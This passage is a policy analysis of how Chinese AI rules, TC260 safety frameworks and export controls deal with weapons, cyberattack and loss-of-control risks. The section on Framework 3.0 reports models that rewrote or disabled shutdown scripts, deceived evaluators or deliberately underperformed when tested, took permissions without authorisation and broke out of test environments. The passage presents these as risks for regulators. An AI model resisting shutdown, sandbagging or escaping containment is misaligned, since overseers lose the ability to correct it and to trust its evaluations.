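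Chen's fears overlap with the yardstick on cyberattacks. He names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which finding software flaws becomes an industrial process and AI is pitted against AI. He warns that attacks now take less skill and money, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

One way to separate the two meanings of security is to ask whether a harm would still be a harm if the Party peacefully lost power. A blackout caused by hackers would be, but a rumour that embarrasses a leader might not. Some problems pass this test without being catastrophic, such as foreign export controls, which would trouble any Chinese government but are only a strategic disadvantage. Some requirements are also too vague to sort. The 2024 basic requirements added an assessment of the "supply chain security" of a model's hardware and software,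 which could be about hidden backdoors, reliable chip deliveries, or both.

Even on cyberattack, the overlap is limited. Chen worries about foreign models attacking China. Rules written to address that worry would strengthen Chinese networks or keep foreign AI out. They needn't check whether a Chinese model could attack networks elsewhere, and a security ministry has little reason of its own to want that ability removed. A foreign judge assessing comparability is concerned with the safety of people outside China, and a rule can be sincerely meant to prevent catastrophe without protecting them.

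Chen's six risks don't include loss of control, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the opening of the essay and summarises it as warning that AI can help create weapons. But in the list, Chen discusses weapons only in the sense of exploiting software flaws and military uses such as targeting.

Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) describes a general list of threats to China that Chen published in April 2026. The list includes foreign-backed subversion and separatism alongside terrorism, espionage and the technology contest. Chen's AI essay follows the same priorities, but they don't represent the whole government's view. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for systems of technical monitoring,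 risk warning and emergency response, Xinhua reported.

Chinese leaders had long promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan found that, in context, this usually referred more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to the technical safety of the systems. Xi's phrase about *human* control is harder to read that way, but he used it in a speech, which creates no duties for developers.

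The amended Cybersecurity Law covers both AI risks and political security. Article 20 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Article 3 now commits all cybersecurity work to the Party's leadership and to Xi's "holistic" doctrine of national security, which treats political security as fundamental. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan concludes in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* ("Building cooperative governance and a shared cybersecurity barrier") that cybersecurity governance must keep to the correct political direction and guidance of public opinion. An official could lawfully use Article 20 to justify monitoring either dangerous capabilities or dissent.

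Chen's proposals are more promising than his list. He asks for stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster legislation on AI research, development, application and oversight, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The drafters of a law covering research and development could use it to close the gap that Article 2 of the Interim Measures leaves around internal models.

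### Limits on manipulation

Manipulation is hard to classify as either a political content concern or a catastrophic risk, because the European code lists it among its four risks and the first item on Chen's list sounds similar. Cowhig describes a fear of persuasive, apparently human discourse that is cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale. Many people in democracies share that fear.

Rules can be sorted by whether they depend on the method or the message. A ban on undisclosed bot networks depends on the method, since it would apply equally to bots that praised the government. A ban on "fake and harmful information" depends on the message, since it lets officials decide which messages are harmful and would not apply to a network of bots repeating the official line. Article 4 also depends on the message. China's labelling rules depend on the method, at least on paper, since AI-generated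 praise of the Party needs a label as well. The duty in Article 10 to prevent minors from becoming addicted to a service or relying on it too much also depends on the method.

Rules about method deserve credit as consumer protection but not as protection against catastrophic risk, because the yardstick includes only the three harms that the European and Californian texts share. A government that wanted to add manipulation to its own list could credit the labelling rules without crediting Article 4. However, a model that manipulates its own operators to avoid a shutdown belongs under loss of control, and labels on its output wouldn't help.

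### Can a political regime deliver safety?

Sheehan (2023) argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that other countries can learn from China's regulations despite their political purpose. He describes disclosure requirements, model audits and technical performance standards as tools that can serve different ends. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) version of the paper compares reusable tools such as the algorithm registry to scaffolding. The existing registry makes each new regulation easier to build, and officials gain know-how in the process.

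The registry's growth supports much of this. But the CAC and its partner agencies issued a new rule each time they extended it, so we can't infer much from its history about what they can do without new law. Every extension has also dealt with content. Staff don't learn to judge answers about pathogens by judging answers about separatism or from a registry form.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to the Asia Society's report from the 2026 World AI Conference, found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. He adds that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so they are unlikely to address those risks unless regulators ask them to. His evidence comes from conversations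 with unnamed people around one conference, so it is a better guide to regulators' priorities than to what any particular reviewer tests. However, it is recent and consistent with the published standard.

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He calls Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking and describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that study frontier risks, of which Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the most technically capable. Yet he sees little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically influence approval. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Chinese research on catastrophic risk seems to be growing mostly outside the process that approves services for public release.

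Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Beijing, and thinks joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has a better chance. The table supports this view. With modest changes, officials could extend the refusal tests and the incident duty to such misuse, but none of the eight requirements was written for a system that acts on its own.

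A more favourable view is that a regime with political aims can still provide safety, because protection doesn't depend on the provider's motives. For example, China wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms because it feared losing control of the news, but they also protect couriers' rest. The same fear led it to require a check before public release. Loke, who comes close to this view, describes the Interim Measures as the groundwork for transparency before and after release, with a focus on prohibited content. She expects Beijing to keep exploring risk tiers and pre-deployment testing for open-weight models.

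This view is right about motives, but it overlooks the limits on testers and computing power. Graylin reports that Chinese developers already find the rules burdensome, and that several argued that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. If so, political testing may take up time that a company would otherwise spend testing for dangerous capabilities. Official reviewers also have reason to put political content first, because they will get into trouble much sooner for a chatbot that insults the leadership than for one whose dangerous chemistry capabilities were never tested. Strict political tests therefore don't show that the system is strict about anything else.

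### Would partial credit endorse censorship?

Graylin writes that sceptics of dealing with Beijing on AI argue, among other things, that China's safety agenda centres on information control, so cooperation could lend legitimacy to content rules that the United States opposes. He thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new to verify.

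Whether crediting a rule for safety also endorses its political controls depends on what the credit is for. An assessor can check by imagining the rule without its political content. A test of whether a model refuses to help with weapons would be just as valuable if the model were never tested on Taiwan, so crediting it rewards nothing political. The same is true of crime reporting and inspections. Without its political content, the first clause of Article 4 would still ban advocating terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Many democracies also restrict such content, but these bans would do little to stop a model from giving neutral technical help with a weapon.

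User identification is harder to classify because it can serve both safety and political control. A narrower rule that required proof of identity only from people seeking help with, say, virology would keep the safety value. The Chinese rule covers ordinary people who want to publish something, and it lets the police trace dissidents as easily as poisoners. Counting the whole rule as safety oversight would mean approving mass surveillance for a benefit that a small part of it could provide. Only restrictions on dangerous functions should count, and only if a provider can show that it has them.

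A foreign government could also do harm by accepting a CAC filing number as proof of safety, even if it reasoned carefully, because it would make Chinese censorship a condition of entry to its own market. A Chinese developer could enter that market only with a model that had passed China's political tests. A model that discussed Taiwan freely would not qualify, although it was no more dangerous.

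A judge can avoid this by following a few rules:

- Credit individual functions, and never the filing as a whole.
- Ask for results on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control separately, and ignore the political scores.
- Give no credit where nobody can separate the two. An overall score of 95% says nothing about weapons.
- State in the published decision that content rules played no part in it. Objections to censored answers can go through other laws, such as those on misleading consumers.

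For example, the CAC might one day require a separate test on weapons. If a foreign laboratory repeated the test on a few Chinese models and got similar results, an assessor could conclude that China's rules partly serve the evaluation function of frontier safety oversight. That conclusion would not depend on the developers' scores on separatism.

Graylin heard a proposal in Shanghai that would make this separation easier. It borrows from private international law, which helps courts handle cross-border disputes without requiring countries to adopt the same laws. China and the United States would keep their own rules but agree on a common vocabulary for AI incidents, thresholds for deciding which are urgent, and shared tests whose results both would recognise. Its supporters' precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies settled how to avoid dangerous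 encounters while remaining adversaries. Under such an arrangement, China could keep testing for core socialist values without asking anyone else to approve.

Chinese officials might still present partial credit as foreign approval of the whole system, whatever the decision said. A judge could make that harder by publishing the full table, including the rows that received no credit. Refusing all credit would reduce this risk, but it would remove one of the CAC's few outside incentives to add weapons questions to a test it already runs.

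## How China's safety frameworks and standards treat loss of control and weapons

TC260, the committee that wrote the filing tests, has also written at length about the dangers those tests leave out. It has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the latest describes models that deceive their evaluators, resist shutdown and break into other organisations' computers. Companies don't have to follow the framework, so its value to a foreign government depends on whether Chinese regulators use it and how readily TC260's guidance becomes mandatory for developers.

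### From a distant scenario to reported behaviour

Framework 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024. Its introduction lists building consensus as one of its aims, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from the European standards expert posted to China. The framework treated loss of control as a future possibility. TC260 could not rule out that AI would one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* groups this scenario with indirect effects such as job losses and data centres' electricity use. Even so, AI Safety in China credited the document with "substantial treatment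 of frontier AI risks".

Version 2.0, released a year later, described a more specific scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and only then starts acquiring resources and copying itself. TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website connected with threats to human survival. The structure stayed the same, but SESEC notes that the committee refined its classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than thirty measures, including a way for developers to roll a model back to an earlier version.

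TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats some loss-of-control risks as present rather than future. The committee writes that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after a user ordered them to shut down. Other models recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems while trying to raise a test score.

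TC260 doesn't name any models, but the last example closely matches the Hugging Face hack from two months earlier. Chinese developers have this problem too. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

According to the box, such behaviour may also leave people unable to interrupt a system and may invalidate safety evaluations. The problem with evaluations applies directly to filing, since none of the scored tests in the basic requirements standard checks whether a model acts differently under observation.

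TC260 now lists deception and resistance to shutdown among the "inherent" risks of AI, alongside hallucination and bias. It still lists AI escaping human control completely among the "derivative" risks, which concern society at large. The classification matters because a developer can look for an inherent flaw and fix it before release, while nobody in particular is responsible for a gradual change in relations between people and machines.

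TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to produce better models. It calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. But the preface proposes no measures, such as requiring laboratories to report how much of their research their own models carry out.

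### Cyberattack, weapons and catastrophe

TC260 distinguishes three ways AI threatens network security. First, attackers can mount complex operations by typing instructions in ordinary language, and could build autonomous cyberweapons and let them spread. Second, defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail. Third, an agent with a legitimate goal may break rules to reach it, form the intention to attack along the way, and start an attack that nobody asked for. The committee says severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning.

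TC260's third risk goes beyond the essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published a day earlier. Chen worried about foreign models attacking China. TC260 is concerned with the agent's own behaviour, regardless of who built it or whose network it attacks, so a developer who took the passage seriously would also be protecting people outside China.

According to Geopolitechs, version 1.0, issued in 2024, already included the possibility that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and version 2.0 covered the spread of such knowledge again. Other official texts have been narrower. The government's arms control white paper of November 2025 flagged the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. AI Safety in China found that the white paper did not address AI's contribution to biological, nuclear or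 radiological weapons, or to cyberattacks.

The CAC itself raised the biological risk in 2026. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, headlined its 10 September brief "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". "AIxBio" means risks from combining AI with biology, such as AI helping someone engineer a pathogen. A warning from the CAC deserves more attention than one from a standards committee, because the CAC decides which services may open to the public. But the warning does not show that the CAC has told its reviewers to test for these risks.

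In its opening statement of principles, TC260 promises only to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks, without naming a body to do so or a date. The same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The next paragraph is firmer, calling for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", though it lists these alongside threats to national security and the public interest.

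### What the framework asks of developers

Version 3.0 calls for stronger safeguards on riskier systems. It grades risk by a system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use, following principles set out in an appendix. This grading is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the European code's capability tiers, but two of its three dimensions measure deployment. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers has few users and no public setting, so it could rank low on both, however capable it was. Only its level of intelligence could raise its grade, and the principle doesn't specify how much intelligence would outweigh a small number of users.

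A Chinese developer would break no rule by putting its strongest model in the lowest grade, or by never grading it. Companies that sign the European code also write their own tiers, so vagueness alone is not a decisive objection to the Chinese grades, but those companies have to act on the tiers they write.

Unlike the Interim Measures, the framework covers development as well as public services. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on", 2026) reports that companies should build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. But the framework's guidance for model developers takes up only about two pages of the Chinese text, which leaves little room for a full testing protocol. The guidance for people who use AI applications is roughly twice as long.

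Two officials interviewed in the same report gave different impressions of how much testing already exists. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released", 2026) shows that both came from bodies that helped draft the framework. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system combining companies' self-assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, however, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

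Li may have been describing how the system was designed, while Wang was describing how it works in practice. Wang's remark is more useful as evidence because he was conceding a weakness in his own agency's field, three years after the Interim Measures took effect. Better guardrail tests could well check whether a model refuses to help with weapons. They would be less useful against a model that hides its abilities, because testers have to see what a model can do before they can judge whether its guardrails are strong enough.

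The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages, covers how to manage the risks of agents. The main text groups those risks by how an agent works. An agent may misuse its identity or permissions, misunderstand or drift away from its goal while planning, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false memories that distort later decisions. Most of these are ordinary security problems, and fixing them would help a bank or a hospital as much as a frontier laboratory. Tight control of permissions would also make it harder for an agent to escape, for example by denying it network credentials.

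### A ruler for regulators

The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translated. Version 3.0 has no higher status. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the fullest account of its legal force in an interview with state television. "Although Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, it serves as a benchmark," he says in excerpts published in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Regulators may follow it when managing the risks of AI products. In the Chinese version, reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!", 2026), he calls it a ruler that a regulator can hold up against a company.

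A provincial official can keep a chatbot off the market until its provider gives satisfactory answers. Nothing prevents that official from asking how the company has dealt with deception or autonomous cyberattack, and a company in a hurry for its filing number would probably reply. Guidance could then have force without a change in the law. But it would apply only to services that providers file, and a foreign government could not check whether officials asked every developer such questions or asked none. Wen describes what regulators may do but gives no example of a regulator doing it.

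The interviewer also told Wen that the framework draws "red lines" by specifying prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. Because the framework is voluntary, these red lines have limited effect in China and even less on anonymous users abroad. TC260 acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair, but presenting them together also suits China, whose companies have built their international reputation on open models.

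### The standards behind the framework

A framework gains force most reliably when TC260 writes a standard based on it and a regulator expects companies to meet that standard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that, in the first quarter of 2025, plans for technical standards included frontier risks. But the national AI security standards that followed a few months later still covered only current harms, as their drafts had.

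TC260 has since set up a working group dedicated to AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The group is an obvious place for the committee to develop frontier standards, but it could just as easily focus on deepfakes and data leaks.

The committee's 90-page report on agents, which the same newsletter describes, is mostly about such everyday problems. It identifies 11 security threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, with countermeasures for each. The main concerns are data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to the next. According to the newsletter, two of the measures reflect some concern about losing human control: limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a running system. The report is research that may contribute to a standard,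 but it sets no requirements itself.

TC260's 2025 emergency response guide covers what a provider should do after something goes wrong with a generative AI service. It sorts incidents by severity, based on damage that has already occurred. These levels differ from the yardstick's capability thresholds, which mark the point at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards, before anyone is harmed. AI Safety in China found that the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly.

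In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies also issued Implementation Opinions on agents, which the newsletter Sinocism published in English. Their stated aim is to promote both the standardised application and the innovative development of agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and the agencies list "operational loss of control" among the security risks.

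This is the closest any of these texts comes to a duty concerning loss of control, and the newspaper describes the provisions as requirements. However, opinions rank below departmental rules and cannot create their own penalties, so an agency could act on a breach only if the company had also broken another rule. The word "improve" is also hard to enforce, because a developer that starts from almost nothing can comply by doing slightly more.

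| Document | Status | Threshold or required test |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Principles for grading risk, which no developer has to apply |
| Emergency response guide (2025) | Guidance | Severity levels for incidents, none for a model's capabilities |
| TC260 report on agents (2026) | Research | None; 11 threats with suggested countermeasures |
| Implementation Opinions on agents (2026) | Policy document of the CAC and other agencies | General instructions to improve control; pass mark not shown |
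| Basic requirements standard (2025) | Formally voluntary, but needed for filing | Required tests, none of them specific to weapons or loss of control |

### Xi Jinping's reference to loss of control

Xi Jinping raised the subject when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Specialists who discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* agreed that it marked a change but disagreed about what the change was.

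Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes, as Sheehan did, that "controllability" has had several meanings in Chinese AI policy. Xi's explicit use of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", to describe AI was new as far as she knows, though he had used the term in January about future technologies in general. She takes it to mean systems that go wrong. She is less sure that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about alignment, meaning whether a model's goals match what its developers intended. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power.

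Arcesati takes Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks as a clue that he might have been worried about flaws in the design of models, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2024, TC260 used "inherent" for problems such as biased data, unexplainable decisions and leaks of personal information, so an official who heard the term in July would have had little reason to think of a model deceiving its evaluators. That reading became more natural in September, after TC260 listed deception as an inherent risk.

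Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focuses on how prominent the passage is. Safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI, if at all. Lu attributes the shift to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Lu argues, China has to engage with concerns that others share if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether this is strategy or opportunism, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

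Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects tighter regulation, most likely including more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers can release. She notes that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, so any new rules would have to leave room for it.

Johanna Costigan of DigiChina argues that China was courting developing countries at the conference, not trying to persuade policymakers in Washington. If she is right, China may have talked about human control partly to present itself as a responsible partner. The talk could still be sincere, but Beijing would have a reason for it whether or not it plans to regulate.

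The speech influenced guidance within two months, when TC260 repeated Xi's calls for risk monitoring, emergency response and human control almost word for word under its principle on loss of control. Not all lower-level officials had given the subject such weight before. AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control from artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

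### Preview of rules or signal of concern

The frameworks could be an early draft of China's binding rules, which is roughly what Sheehan and Singer expect, or a way for the state to express concern without obliging anyone to act. TC260's record is a fair way to judge between these readings, because some of its earlier documents became compulsory in practice.

The basic requirements standard is the best example. The Interim Measures required a security assessment but did not specify what to test. TC260 specified this in the standard about six months later, and the CAC in practice made compliance with it a condition of filing.

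Labelling is the clearest case of a framework topic that is now a binding duty, but the deep synthesis rules had already required watermarks twenty months before Framework 1.0. Overreliance on AI is a similar case. Geopolitechs lists it among the concerns of the first two frameworks, and the rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 address emotional dependence. But the Interim Measures had already required providers to keep minors from becoming addicted.

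In all three cases, a binding rule on the subject already existed, and TC260 added detail or restated the concern. The cases therefore don't show a framework creating a duty on a subject the law did not already cover. The passages on loss of control and weapons have no such rule to build on, and none has become binding.

The history of the clause on long-term risks also counts against the optimistic reading. TC260 dropped the clause from the draft of a national standard that companies must meet, then four months later addressed the same risks in Framework 1.0, which is voluntary.

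TC260 took half a year to turn the vague assessment duty into a working test, but no frontier test has followed in the more than two years since Framework 1.0. Part of the delay may be justified, since testing an agent for deception is much harder than marking a chatbot's answers, and Wen dates the arrival of autonomous agents only to the end of 2025. But TC260 could have added questions about weapons at any time, because they would fit the existing format.

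In September 2025, Geopolitechs suggested a different role for the frameworks, as a partial substitute for regulation. In its view, the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding law after its generative AI rules, and the annual updates to the frameworks let the agency keep its influence in the meantime. The CAC has since issued the companion rules, so it is still willing to make some binding law, but those rules also concern how a service affects its users.

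For now, the evidence favours the second reading, though less strongly for misuse than for loss of control. The duty to assess public services already exists, so TC260 could turn its warnings about weapons and cyberattack into filing requirements by revising one standard, much as it did before. Wang's call for better guardrail tests makes such a revision a little more likely. A new entry for weapons with its own pass mark would be good evidence that the frameworks were a preview.

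Only a new rule or law could require companies to look for loss of control during testing. A revised standard would not be enough, because the behaviour in TC260's own examples can occur during a test, before there is a public service to file. For now, Chinese laboratories can choose whether to check that their newest models will accept a shutdown command. China's senior diplomat for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August that research on broader AI legislation was accelerating, according to The Straits Times.

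## Whether any Chinese authority can stop the release of a dangerous model

If Chinese officials learned that a new model could break into electricity grids, they could block it without a frontier safety law, as long as another power covered the case. They could refuse its filing, suspend the service after launch, use export rules to keep the technology in the country, or tell the company not to release it.

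| Means | Who decides | Legal ground | Is dangerous capability a stated ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a filing | Provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | Article 17 of the Interim Measures | No |
| Suspending a live service | The CAC and other agencies, such as the police | Article 21 of the Interim Measures; deep synthesis rules | No, though some dangerous answers count as illegal content |
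| Export registration | Commerce ministry | Foreign Trade Law and Announcement No. 48 | No, but a draft list of controlled technologies includes some dangerous ones |
| Informal instruction | Not shown | None published | Not shown |

### Filings and live services

Refusing a filing keeps a chatbot from the mainland public, but the Interim Measures do not prohibit the developer from using the model internally or publishing its weights abroad.

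Once a service is running, Article 21 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC and other agencies order the provider to correct a violation. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. They couldn't use this power against a model just because it was very good at hacking, since that isn't a violation. They could act on illegal answers, but only after someone had received them.

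The deep synthesis rules are easier to invoke. If officials find fairly large "information security risks" in a service, they can make the provider suspend new registrations or other functions, even if nobody has broken a rule. A model that finds software flaws for anyone who asks might pose such a risk, but a company could dispute this because the rules are mainly about synthetic content. It could also argue that a suspension exceeds the light penalties that departmental rules are allowed to create, though officials would probably call it a corrective measure rather than a penalty.

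In any case, suspension works only against a model that runs on its developer's own servers.

### What Announcement No. 48 requires now

Export rules come closest to covering the publication of weights abroad. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which asked for comments on adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The additions are still only a draft, but the announcement has required companies to register exports of those 40 technologies since the day it was issued.

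A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports already under way. The ministry can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice, so it could extend the duty quickly if a release worried it.

Registrants mainly have to report who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it will cost. None of these items concerns the model's dangerous capabilities, the developer's tests or its safeguards. Some would also be hard to fill in for an open-weight release, which has no particular recipient, destination or price.

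The announcement doesn't mention an approval decision or grounds for refusing approval. A ministry spokesperson said its purpose was to learn what companies planned to export, manage exports better and guard against potential risks (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, "Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue", 2026). Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Officials could ask a company to stop when it registers, but the written rules only require the company to inform them.

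### What the draft catalogue would add

The draft would turn some of these registrations into licence applications. Rong Zhihui, writing in the magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the details in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world", 2026). The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
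- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

California's SB 53 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations to impose duties to assess and disclose catastrophic risk, while the Chinese draft uses it to require an export licence. Even so, the ministry has proposed a definition based on the models themselves, which the filing rules lack. China could reuse this definition if it ever wanted to impose safety duties on frontier developers.

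The ranking test would have to change first, because a model that helps people make pathogens stays just as dangerous after ten better models overtake it, but would no longer meet the test. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect an industrial lead, which has been one use of the catalogue. The previous revision, in July 2025, added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) treats that addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

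According to Rong, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would hardly affect the open versions of the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The exemption does not apply to ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed.

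Other entries deal directly with dangerous capabilities. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would restrict exports of AI technology for discovering software vulnerabilities and of agents above certain performance levels, such as those that can break a task into at least 20 steps and carry them out reliably. The biomedical part of the list would ban exports of certain technologies involving pathogens.

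The spokesperson justified the entry on malicious code partly by citing the harm that terrorists or other non-state groups could do with such code, including to "the common security of humanity". This reasoning covers harm to people outside China, unlike the minister of state security's essay on foreign models attacking Chinese networks. The entry gives China a written but not yet binding ground for stopping the export of some dangerous technology.

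The ban's scope depends on whether a general model that can write malware counts as "malicious code generation technology". If it does, the ban could apply to most of the strongest models. The ministry probably means specialised tools, since the spokesperson also promised that most AI technology could still leave the country freely.

The proposal is much more lenient toward open-source releases. Their developers would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as allowing export more or less as soon as the company reports it. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would require a licence, though the rules would be easier if the Chinese company used its own cloud abroad. Access through an app, a website or an API would fall outside the rules. Officials would therefore examine a private installation for one foreign bank more closely than the public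 release of the same weights.

This is the wrong order for catastrophic risk, because a company can monitor a known customer but can't recall a model once the public has downloaded it. It is reasonable as industrial policy, since China wants the world to build on its open models but doesn't want a foreign rival to acquire the technology behind its closed ones.

The comment period closed on 15 November. It appears that no final catalogue had been published by early December, so the registration duty remains in force and the three tests are not yet conditions for a licence.

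### The clearance of DeepSeek and MiniMax

The first known registrations were completed within six days of the announcement. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). The mention of rights suggests that officials treat registration as permission, much as the CAC does with filing, although the announcement doesn't describe it that way.

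The ministries issued the announcement on a Friday afternoon and the post appeared the following Thursday, leaving four full working days for any review. That is far too short for a serious evaluation of dangerous capabilities, unless officials had started earlier or relied on the companies' own results. Both are possible, since officials had been consulting AI companies for months. But according to Stan's summary, the post explained the policy in terms of training data, sensitive uses and computing power, and apparently didn't mention any test for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

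The clearance also changed little for foreign users. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, and the proposed controls would not cover online access. The two companies received official approval for licensing and open release. A foreign government could take this as evidence that the registration system is operating, but it does not show whether anyone checked the models for safety.

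### Instructions without a published order

Chinese officials may not need any of these procedures. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford University, has no doubt that the government can stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster is probably right that the government can stop a release. But his conclusion about the three models assumes that officials had looked at the risks. They may have let the releases go ahead because nobody had tested the models for anything dangerous.

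From June 2026, China's commerce ministry led closed-door discussions with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the restrictions might have covered both open-weight and closed models. For open releases, the draft that came out in October is close to the lenient end of that range of options.

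Accounts of the motive for the draft differ. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, describes growing worry about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. Two people involved in the talks said the aim was to prevent the West from acquiring China's technology and star start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The draft serves both aims. None of these accounts mentions an official telling a company to hold back a particular model.

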